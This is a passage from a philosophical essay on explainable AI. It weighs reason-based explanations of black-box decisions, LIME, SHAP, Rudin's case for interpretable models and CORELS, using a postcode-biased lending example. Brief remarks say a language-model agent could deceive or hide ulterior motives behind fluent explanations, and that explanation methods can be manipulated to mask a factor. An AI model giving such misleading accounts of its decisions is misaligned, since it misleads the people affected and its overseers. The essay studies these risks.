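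Design publicity also covers the operative reasons of the people behind the system. Loi and colleagues require the published goals to match the organisation's reasons for deploying it. A lender that flagged the postcode to exclude people from one district could not truthfully publish accurate prediction as its only aim.

Babic and colleagues mention the bribed judge in a footnote, as an extreme exception to the rule that an appeal court reviews only the stated reasons. But if sound reasons were always enough, the bribe would not matter when the judge's opinion was sound. A bribe may make mistakes more likely, but the appeal court can look for mistakes in the opinion itself. The more natural objection is that money should not have influenced the decision at all. The applicant can make the same objection to the use of her postcode, if the lender had no right to use it. In another footnote,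 Babic and colleagues accept that a misleading narrative is to that extent a worse justification, and the lender's letter misleads the applicant about why she was refused.

Defenders of this view could accept all this and still ask for much less than a full explanation. They could modify their view to say that a justification is enough provided that no forbidden factor made the difference. The lender could test this even on a black box, by changing the postcode on each application and counting how many results changed. The applicant's refusal would become an approval, and the lender would have found its problem without understanding anything else about the model. But this test works only for factors that somebody has thought to forbid, and it can miss other inputs that stand in for them. Before DeGrave and colleagues investigated what chest X-ray models used, few people would have thought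 to forbid the style of the left and right markers.

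## The view that a system's reasons are those that predict its behaviour

The lender can test whether its model relies on the postcode just by observing how the model behaves. Some philosophers think behaviour can also reveal a system's reasons. If they are right, even a black-box model can have operative reasons, and a person can state them truthfully after the decision without knowing how the model works inside.

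### Predicting a chess computer

The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting from the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up, which could work for anything in principle but is usually far too slow. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that the thing's parts will do what they are there to do. Dennett remarks that nobody uses fundamental physics to predict a chainsaw when a diagram of its moving parts is at hand. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent and expecting it to do what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

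Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. If you assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and knows where the pieces are, you can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to choose one of the top four or so. Tracing the electric currents or working through millions of lines of code would take far more effort. On Dennett's theory, people can simply say that a thing has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as having them makes it easier to predict than studying its design does.

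Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, applies this theory to neural networks. He imagines a network that rates prisoners up for parole. Its "beliefs" include the facts it receives about each prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, for instance that anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 is a high risk. Someone who knew these generalisations could predict many of its ratings, though they are hard to find. Zerilli thinks we can judge the network's decisions the same way whether or not anything inside it corresponds to these "beliefs", and he does not claim that it has beliefs in the way people do.

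### How well must an explanation predict?

Zerilli has two arguments for accepting such explanations. One is that when a machine takes over an official's job, people should judge it by the standards they applied to the official, unless they have a special reason not to. Officials explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted. A council might say it banned tall buildings because it wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. Scans of the councillors' brains would be much less useful to residents. The comparison assumes that people are about as opaque as neural networks, which *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes.

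Zerilli also argues, without relying on the comparison, that an explanation must be brief enough for the person affected to understand and must track the system's behaviour. To know why a system reached a decision, people must know which factors were at work, meaning those that would let them predict the same result if the same events happened again. He asks for predictions that are significantly better than chance, including on inputs new to the system, and at least as accurate as those that human deciders' explanations support. But prediction alone is not enough, since someone could predict every output by running a copy of the model without understanding anything.

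An explanation can predict a system's behaviour and still count against its decision. Zerilli cites a model that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is short, predicts the model's answers, and gives anyone who knows about wolves enough reason to reject them. Babic and colleagues would look for good grounds for an output, whereas Zerilli wants to find out the model's grounds and then judge them.

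He accepts that people sometimes need to know more about how a system works. The brief explanation may predict badly, for instance because very many inputs matter about equally. Engineers need the details to control or repair a system. People may also know a model's reason without knowing how to interpret it. For example, a model might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, and until someone works that out, nobody can tell whether the model's advice is sound.

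Zerilli also suggests that the simpler a system is, the fuller the explanation people should expect. The lender's formula is simple, so he would probably just ask to see it. But suppose the lender replaced it with a neural network that gave every applicant the same score as before. Among people with an income of 40, the network would refuse those outside the flagged area with a debt ratio above 43 and those inside it with a ratio above 30. Suppose also that every whole-number ratio from 20 to 60 is equally common, and that one person in ten lives in the flagged area.

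| Explanation | Correct predictions | Prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses people with a ratio above 38 | 87% | refused |
| It refuses people with a ratio above 43 | 97% | approved |
| It refuses people with a ratio above 43, or above 30 in the flagged area | 100% | refused |

The top row gives the reason stated in the lender's letter. Someone who expected every application to succeed would be right only 55 per cent of the time, so the stated reason predicts decisions much better than that without mentioning the postcode. Raising the limit to 43 makes the explanation more accurate overall, but it then gets the applicant's own case wrong. All its mistakes concern people in the flagged area, who have the most reason to complain but are too few to reduce its overall accuracy much.

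A defender of this view should therefore ask for the explanation that predicts best, or for one that also predicts what would happen if a single fact about the applicant changed. The letter fails both tests. Zerilli could accept the stricter one, since he agrees that a legal explanation should show how far a particular input influenced the result. Comparing the network's explanations with human ones helps less. If the lender's staff used to reject people because of their postcode but cite their debts as the reason, an explanation of the network could be as accurate as theirs and have the same fault.

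Zerilli would also accept some explanations that people who insist on the actual reason would call false. He considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but has no information about race. He thinks citing race as the reason for someone's high score would be somewhat misleading, but still valuable if race predicted the scores accurately. Suppose most people in the flagged area are Black and few people elsewhere are. The applicant might then learn more about what is wrong with the lender's formula from "it marks down Black applicants" than from "it takes off 40 points for your postcode". But the first explanation would be wrong about her white next-door neighbour, who loses the same 40 points.

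### Herbert, April and the hiring system

Zerilli is mainly concerned with people affected by a decision. *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) considers the person who receives a model's recommendation and must answer for following or overriding it. Baum and colleagues want such a person because a fully automated decision may wrong someone and leave nobody to blame. The developers may not have been able to foresee that particular output, or may have built the best system anyone could.

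Putting a person in charge is not enough, because people are directly responsible for what they do only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. In Baum and colleagues' example, Herbert, a manager, rejects April, a Black applicant, because a hiring system recommends it. The system is biased, but Herbert has good reason to trust it. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her.

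In a more detailed version, Herbert has read the ten best applications himself and put April in his top three. She has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language, and she has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. A trustworthy organisation has approved the system, but Herbert knows such systems can have hidden faults. It may be biased against April, or it may have detected that people with her mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. He can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether or not he follows the recommendation.

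Baum and colleagues conclude that a system that gives no reasons is pointless when it agrees with Herbert, and that it prevents him from deciding responsibly when it disagrees and his own reasons are inconclusive. This seems too strong. A second opinion can reasonably make him more confident even if it comes without reasons. Baum and colleagues also concede that a track record may sometimes settle a disagreement, but a track record is hard to establish in hiring because companies rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

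If Herbert knew the system's reasons, he could compare them with his own. He might find that he had overestimated April's experience, or that he and the system had the same facts but weighed them differently. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Neither Herbert nor the system counts Yale in April's favour. The system also treats the bribe as evidence against her integrity, but Herbert is not very scrupulous and thinks a rich, well-connected family would be useful to the company. He might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still could not tell whether the system counted the bribe against her or only stopped counting Yale in her favour.

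Baum and colleagues use "a model's reasons" to mean information that plays a certain part in determining its output, whether or not the model is aware of anything. They allow an explanation to leave out minor reasons but not to include invented ones. They also want it to give the strength of each reason, which is more than Zerilli asks for. A loan officer who heard only that the applicant's debts were too high would probably accept the refusal. If she heard that the postcode had lowered the score by 40 points, she might recognise the neighbourhood and suspect discrimination. Baum and colleagues expect Herbert to have the same suspicion when he sees that a zip code counted heavily.

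However, they accept that people usually can't read these reasons directly off a neural network, so they suggest finding them in a surrogate model. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on invented reasons, because one model can imitate another's outputs in a different way. Further tests would narrow the possibilities. For example, if the bribe only cancels out Yale, it should make no difference to an applicant whose mother offered a bribe but failed to get her into Yale.

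In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue more generally that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. Success is some evidence that a system responds to the right considerations, but the chest X-ray models did very well on their original test images largely by using the wrong features.

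### The case against attributing reasons to models

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects both Zerilli's proposal and that of Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanation into causal or dispositional theories and interpretative ones, and argues that neither kind fits black-box models and the methods people use to explain them.

Davidson's theory belongs to the causal family, which identifies an agent's reason with a state that causes the action or disposes the agent to perform it. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in a black-box model could ground a normative attitude, that is, treating something as counting for or against a decision. Causing an output is not enough, as Ines's bad night shows. The loan formula subtracts points for the postcode and for debt, but it does not treat either as counting against lending. Baum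 and colleagues can reply that by "reason" they only mean information with a certain function. But then the word is almost another name for an operative factor, and people who hear it may expect it to mean more.

Interpretative theories explain an action by showing it in a positive light from the agent's own point of view, without having to find a particular inner state. Graff argues that anyone who offers such an explanation should be able to answer normative why-questions about the decider accurately, and must assume that the decider has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Someone who knows Ines can easily tell a colleague why the criticism mattered so much to her: a customer heard it, and she cares about being respected. It is harder to answer an applicant who asks why her address should count as heavily as 13 extra points on her debt ratio. The formula has no point of view of its own,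 though the people who wrote it may have had an answer.

Zerilli admits that a parole network's desires are somewhat trivial, because it only reproduces the kind of response it learned in training. This helps Graff, since an aim like that cannot show why a prisoner's age should matter. The intentional stance also does not make the loan formula easier to predict, because someone who assumes that it "wants" to avoid bad loans would still have to find out about the 40 points.

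Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these models better, and that explaining their outputs by reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on them too much. His dissertation, *Decision makers without reasons* (2026), also calls such reason-based explanations misleading. A loan officer told that the formula had refused someone "because she has too much debt" might assume, as with a colleague, that it had allowed for a debt the applicant was about to pay off, which the formula cannot do.

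Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects to asking automated systems for reasons. To ask someone for reasons is to treat them as a rational being like oneself, and she thinks treating an automated system this way is as misguided as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. She allows that people may still need reasons. In her example, a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The lender may use loan history because it shows how responsibly people handle credit, or only because it correlates with being well off, which is arguably less fair. The applicant needs to know which in order to judge the refusal properly.

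Taylor allows that a model may have reasons "by proxy", from the company that uses it. But companies often keep these secret too, so she recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. This could expose unintended harm across many borrowers, but it would not help the applicant in a month when every decision happened to fit the debt policy. Taylor thinks it can also be reasonable to judge secretive companies by outcomes alone. That seems too generous to the lender, which could find out who added the postcode and why.

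### An agent that plans and revises

The objections are most convincing when a model only turns inputs into a score or a ranking. Suppose the lender instead gives its applications to an agent built on a language model, a program that makes a plan, looks things up and revises the plan as it learns more. The lender instructs the agent to lend to people who can afford to repay. The agent calculates one applicant's debt ratio as 40 and plans to refuse her. Then it finds in her bank statements that her car loan ends next month, asks her to confirm this, recalculates the ratio as 31 and approves the loan.

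The intentional stance is useful here because nobody could work out what the agent would do by studying the billions of numbers inside the language model. Someone who assumes that the agent is trying to find out what the applicant can afford, and that it believes her bank statements, can predict a good deal. For example, the agent would probably have refused her if the car loan had two more years to run, and it would probably treat a student loan that was about to end as it treated the car loan.

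Graff's conditions also look easier to meet. The agent's concern with what people can afford is recognisable, and its belief about the applicant's debts changes with the evidence. If someone asks why the date of her last car payment matters, we can answer that she will have more money for the new loan after that date. This answer shows the approval in a positive light, given what the agent is trying to do. Taylor's comparison with a tree becomes less apt, because a loan officer can point out a mistake to the agent and it may change its decision.

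But Graff requires accurate answers to why-questions, and a language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not it is accurate. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's standard that people who give a reason take on commitments, and must repair or withdraw the reason if it conflicts with their other commitments. Muhammad examines one short answer from the language model Claude Sonnet, but one answer is too little to show whether a model keeps its commitments. The lender's agent's decisions on hundreds of applications would provide better evidence. If the agent told one applicant that debts about to end do not matter and then refused the next because of such a debt, people would have good grounds to doubt its explanation.

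The agent's concern with affordability may also be only the lender's, if the agent would pursue high fees just as readily when instructed to. Employees adopt their employers' aims too, but they usually have other concerns that limit what they will do for pay. Good predictions also do not answer Graff's objection to causal theories, because they do not show that any state of the agent amounts to treating something as a reason. Whether one does may depend on the agent's internal mechanisms.

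One of Zerilli's assumptions is also unsafe for an agent of this kind, which can pursue several aims and adapt what it tells people. He assumed that a parole network would act on its beliefs about risk, because he thought the models he discussed were too unsophisticated to deceive anyone or have ulterior motives. Zerilli himself says that if a parole officer secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release, the officer's decisions will remain obscure until someone exposes the motive.

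The agent might also refuse people from the flagged area more often although the postcode never appears in its plans. In the formula, the postcode and debt have the same status because each is a number that changes the score, but in the agent their status might differ. The agent could drop a mistaken belief about someone's debts when a loan officer corrected it, while the postcode went on affecting its decisions. The postcode would then be like Ines's tiredness, a cause of the refusals but not a reason for them, and even a truthful statement of the agent's reasons would leave it out.

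## The view that only interpretable models can give an account

Anyone who reads the lender's original formula can see that a flagged postcode lowers the score by 40 points. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and hardly anyone disagrees. The dispute is over complex models. For these, Lundberg and Lee would build a second, simpler model that approximates the first and use it to explain the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the second model cannot account for the first model's decisions, and that people should make important decisions with models they can read.

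If a model is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret, publishing it solves the problem. Complexity is a harder problem. In the loan formula, a flagged postcode lowers every applicant's score by the same 40 points. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that in a neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others. The same postcode might lower one applicant's score by 60 points and leave another's unchanged, and a list of the network's internal numbers would not show whose score fell.

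### LIME

One popular method, LIME, tries to describe the black box only in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain a refusal, LIME works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with a different income, debt ratio or postcode.
2. Run the black box on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real application.
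4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and present its weights as the explanation.

Formally, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is a simplified description of z. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets further from x. L therefore measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity in g. For instance, Ω may rule out explanations that use more than a handful of inputs.

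LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94 per cent of the test posts right. LIME explained one prediction by words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

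Applied to the loan formula's scores, with no limit on the number of inputs, LIME would return the formula's own weights. With a limit of one input, the result would depend on how the copies were made. Suppose half of them have a flagged postcode, so that the postcode typically moves the score 20 points from its average. Each point of debt ratio moves it by 3. If the copies' debt ratios typically differ from their average by more than about 7 points, debt affects the copies' scores more than postcode does, and LIME selects debt. If the debt ratios are closer together and incomes hardly vary, it selects the postcode. (This ignores the closeness weights.) *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on LIME, likewise warns that fitting the explanation introduces its own uncertainty.

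Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box behaves very irregularly even for inputs close to the case being explained, there may be no simple model that explains the decision faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and telling the user the result.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. With M inputs, the share of input i is

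φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. This amounts to revealing the applicant's details one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when detail i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order. Before anything is revealed, the expected output is the average for some group of people. The shares always add up to the difference between this average, called the *baseline*, and the applicant's actual output. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other division of this additive kind has that property and two others: an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

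When a score is a weighted sum of inputs that are independent of one another, each input's share is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 30, and 20 per cent of applicants live in the flagged area. The average score is then 602. Suppose also that the approved applicants have the same averages except for a debt ratio of 25, so their average score is 617.

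| Input | Share, compared with all applicants | Share, compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −40 × (1 − 0.2) = −32 | −32 |
| Debt ratio | −3 × (40 − 30) = −30 | −3 × (40 − 25) = −45 |
| Income | 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 | −20 |
| Final score | 602 − 82 = 520 | 617 − 97 = 520 |

Both columns are exact, and both end at the applicant's score of 520. But the main reason for her low score is her postcode in one column and her debt in the other. (Fewer of the approved applicants would probably live in the flagged area, but even if none did, the postcode's share would be −40, still smaller than debt's.) The columns answer different questions, and Shapley's formula doesn't determine which one the lender should answer. A lender that wanted to keep the postcode out of its letter could compare her with approved applicants from the flagged area. The postcode's share would then be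 zero, because their postcodes are flagged too.

SHAP's attributions also depend on whether it explains the score or the decision. Suppose we compare the applicant with one person who has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and no flag, and who gets a loan with a score of 610. We then replace this person's details with the applicant's one at a time. The applicant's debt and income together lower the score to 560, and her postcode and income lower it to 550, which is still just enough for a loan. Her debt and postcode lower it to 540, and the lender refuses. The refusal therefore comes as soon as both debt and postcode have been replaced, and each is the second of the two to be replaced in three of the six possible orders. When SHAP explains the decision, it gives debt and postcode half the responsibility each and income none, although income took 20 points off her score.

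### A rule that matches 920 decisions out of 1,000

LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time, but a surrogate can also approximate a whole model. Suppose the lender uses the neural network that gives the same scores as the formula, and an analyst who cannot see inside it proposes the rule "refuse if the debt ratio is above 38". She tests the rule on 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Network refuses | Rule agrees with network |
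|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 38 or less | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Ratio above 38, flagged area | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ratio above 38, elsewhere | 140 | 60 | 60 |

Although the rule agrees with the network on 920 applicants, all 80 of its mistakes are about people with high debts who live outside the flagged area and got a loan. Their cases would reveal the role of the postcode, because they show that a ratio above 38 doesn't lead to a refusal by itself. The rule is right about only 60 of the 140 applicants with high debts outside the flagged area. If the lender tested the rule only on people it had refused, who are the ones likely to complain, the rule would be right every time.

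The analyst could improve the rule by adding a condition, so that it refuses applicants whose ratio is above 38 and whose postcode is flagged. This rule agrees with the network on 940 applicants. But methods for finding short explanations penalize each added condition. If the penalty were three percentage points of agreement, a gain of two would be too small to keep the postcode in the explanation, even though it would still affect the decisions.

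### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The main objection, in Rudin's words, is that "explanations must be wrong." A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and one that doesn't match perfectly is wrong about some cases. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and someone who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether she is one of those people.

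This argument works against surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but it does not rule out true statements about a single decision. For example, "She would have got the loan at another address" is exactly true of the network, even though that sentence could not replace the network. The two columns of SHAP shares are also exact, so their problem is not a mismatch with the model.

Rudin's second objection is that a surrogate may use different inputs from the original model even if it matches every output. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this did not follow, because race may predict a model's scores even if the model never uses it. Zerilli was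 willing to cite race in such a case, but Rudin would call that a summary of the model's predictions and keep the word "explanation" for an account of what the model computes.

Explanations can also leave out so much that they explain nothing. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of the parts of a photograph that a network attended to, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". People who saw only the map for the correct label might think they understood why the network chose it.

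An interpretable model avoids these problems because there is no second model to compare with the first. A surrogate may omit the postcode to stay short even though the network uses it, but if the lender makes its decisions with a short rule that omits the postcode, the postcode plays no direct part in them.

Surrogates are also open to abuse, since people can deliberately manipulate methods such as LIME and SHAP into giving misleading explanations.

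### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's argument would matter less if interpretable models made much worse decisions. She calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily costs interpretability, at least for data organised into meaningful columns, such as income, age or number of arrests. Her best-known evidence comes from a program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

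share of cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

In the main experiment λ was 0.005, so a rule earned its place only by removing at least half a percentage point of error. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, the 2017 paper on CORELS, reports a test on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, whom the county had scored with COMPAS before trial. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. A typical list predicted a new charge for

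- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no new charge for everybody else. The researchers divided the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, with standard deviations of nearly two points, so the two were about equally good. Neither was very good, because 46 per cent of these people did face a new charge, and predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

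COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if staff mistyped one answer in a hundred, more than half of the questionnaires would contain an error, and she reports that such errors have sometimes changed the outcome of bail decisions. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out. A judge who could read the three rules would see at once which factors they omit.

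People sometimes read too much into this comparison. CORELS matched a secret model, but that model may not have been complex. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. For complex models, Rudin relies on other studies of recidivism, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones did about equally well. She also relies on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

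### Many equally good models

We have reason to expect results like these because very different models often fit the same data almost equally well, as the statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses describe the same crime in conflicting ways. Páez makes the same point about deep neural networks, whose training can reach any of an extremely large number of solutions with similar accuracy. Having more good models improves the chance that at least one is simple, but doesn't guarantee it.

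In the CORELS experiment, for example, some of the ten runs produced a list with a fourth rule, which predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The data gave little reason to prefer one list over the other, but a 24-year-old with two prior offences would have been high-risk on one and low-risk on the other. Even if he could read and understand the list, he would not learn from it why the court was using that one.

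Páez goes further. He thinks that because many possible networks would be equivalent, nobody can verify which one produced an output, so nobody can give a true explanation of it. He seems to confuse whether the training data determine which network the lender ends up with and whether the lender can tell which network it used. The data may not determine the network, but the lender has a particular one on its computer and can run it as often as it likes. The abundance of models does show that the lender didn't have to use the postcode to make accurate predictions. If another model predicts repayments equally well without it, the lender has to justify its choice.

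Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stricter rule would prohibit the lender's network, because the old formula gives the same scores.

### When explanations disagree

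The two columns of SHAP shares came from one method, but different methods can also disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated what data scientists do when this happens. They interviewed 25 people who worked with such methods at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

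Krishna and colleagues also proposed ways to measure disagreement. The simplest is the proportion of the top k inputs that two explanations share. For the two columns above, this is 0 when k is 1 and 1 when k is 2, even though the columns rank the top two inputs in opposite orders. They compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. In a separate study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

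The SHAP example shows that disagreement does not prove either explanation false. Disagreement matters for accountability because the person who must answer for the decision can choose among the explanations, and may have no better reason for the choice than convenience. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to control how much the explanations disagree. The lender would then have fewer difficult choices to make, but two methods can agree because they both miss the same thing.

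In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more basic limit on methods that, like SHAP, are *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the baseline. Linear means that the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares. Even for moderately flexible models, including neural networks, a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves.

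Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between the baseline score and the applicant's score, but it does not determine how the score changes between those two points. Two networks might both give her debt ratio a share of −30, yet paying off a little debt could raise her score in one and lower it in the other. Someone who knew only the share could not tell which. The theorem shows only that these methods *can* fail. On the lender's formula, a negative share for debt correctly indicates that less debt would help.

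Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know. Running the model many times can then work better than a complicated attribution method. Changing the applicant's postcode and running the network again is a test of this kind.

### Useful falsehoods

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) thinks critics ask too much of a surrogate. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, he accepts that surrogates work differently from the black box and sometimes give different outputs, but denies that they therefore provide little understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another, but students who learn it understand gases better.

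Fleisher describes three ways deliberate falsehoods help, and he finds all three in LIME. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can show that a factor is unimportant by setting it to zero, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. They can also remove factors that do matter, so that people can concentrate on a different pattern, as the bat model does with sexual reproduction.

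The last two have different implications for someone reading an explanation. If the explanation gives the postcode no weight, the postcode may have made no difference, or someone may have set it aside to concentrate on debt. Physicists know which of these applies to the gas law and roughly when the law stops being accurate, but the applicant knows neither of these things about the explanation. And setting a factor aside helps only people who are not asking about that factor.

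Fleisher answers part of this, because he thinks people should judge surrogates by the same standards as scientific models, including how well they predict. A biologist cannot rerun the evolution of bats, but the lender can test the surrogate on any imaginary applicant, including high-debt applicants outside the flagged area. Fleisher also admits that the disagreement between methods is a real problem and that successful uses may be rare so far. Páez similarly thinks that surrogates are always false but may be "true enough", and that people show they understand a system by using it successfully.

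Fleisher is strict, however, about what a lender owes an applicant. If the lender tells someone that it refused her because her income was too low, he writes, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". By that standard, the analyst's rule might be useful for studying the network, but the lender could not use it to answer the applicant.

### Text and images

The other main reply is that many tasks have no interpretable model to use. Babic and colleagues suggest that a simple replacement is likely to exist when a few well-chosen quantities can capture most of what matters in the data. Finding those quantities can be hard even for a table of numbers, and for text or images it may be that nobody knows what they are.

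Rudin replies that people can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having the model compare a new case with past ones. In her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. But she wrote this in 2018, before lenders could use a language model to read an applicant's bank statements, which no short list of rules can do.

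The lender could still have a language model read the statements and fill in a form, for example "debt ratio 40, car loan ends next month", and then use a formula that anyone can read to decide from the form. How the model reads the statements would remain a black box, but a loan officer could check each entry against the statement. This would not work for a chest X-ray, where recognising the disease is most of the decision. Even here, Rudin thinks explanations have some value. She discusses a network that picked up on the word "portable" on X-ray images, which showed what kind of machine had taken them, and says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

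Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a surrogate for a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and that experts should verify the system's outputs instead. Calling a surrogate's faithfulness unknown is fairer than calling the surrogate "wrong", as Rudin does, because it may happen to be accurate. But theirs is a position paper, and part of its evidence is a review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. That review found most of the explanations shallow, but it cannot show how well the methods work on current models. Verifying outputs also works better for a diagnosis, which later tests may confirm, than for a loan refusal.

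### Readable rules can be bad rules

The lender's original formula already meets Rudin's demand for an interpretable model, since it has three inputs and a clerk could work it out on paper. But like the organ queue that penalises owners of red sports cars, it shows people which factors decide the outcome without justifying their use.

The three rules from Broward County raise this problem for real defendants. The first rule classes a 19-year-old man with no prior offences as likely to face a new charge, but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The rules never mention race, but like COMPAS they wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants much more often than for white ones. The CORELS researchers suggest this may be because the Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6. They say it is unclear whether their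 models are fair, but that people can debate this more easily when they can see the rules. The young man's lawyer could read the first rule aloud in court and ask why his client's age and sex should count against him. To answer, the court would need an argument about what it may hold against a defendant, which the rule does not provide.

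## Which purposes require the actual reasons

The young man's lawyer in Broward County needs to know the rule and needs the court to defend it. Other people want other things from an account, so the lender's letter might fail the applicant and still be good enough for someone else. For each purpose, we can ask whether a justification that is true but did not produce the decision would be enough, such as, in the loan case, that the applicant's debt ratio is above the policy's limit.

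Most of the purposes come from two works. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanations because they have an interest in informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan around the rules, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. She thinks this interest matters especially when people cannot avoid the institution that has power over them. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) examine why the law so often requires reasons. They find that giving reasons improves decisions, supports due process (notice and a chance to be heard), respects people as agents, and strengthens the institution's authority, partly by guiding later cases.

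### Correcting an error

Suppose the lender refused the applicant because it had flagged her postcode by mistake, but told her that her debts were too high. She will check her debts, find that the figure is right and give up. If the lender had told her about the postcode, she could have asked it to check its list and reverse the refusal.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) makes the general case against philosophers who think an accurate model needs no explanation. He argues that even if only outcomes matter, they will improve over time if people can find out why a mistake happened and prevent it from recurring. Sometimes the cause is clear from the outputs. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the shape and colour were an obvious explanation. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that knowing the cause may not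 be enough to fix a neural network, because engineers can often do little except retrain it, whereas the lender can delete the 40 points.

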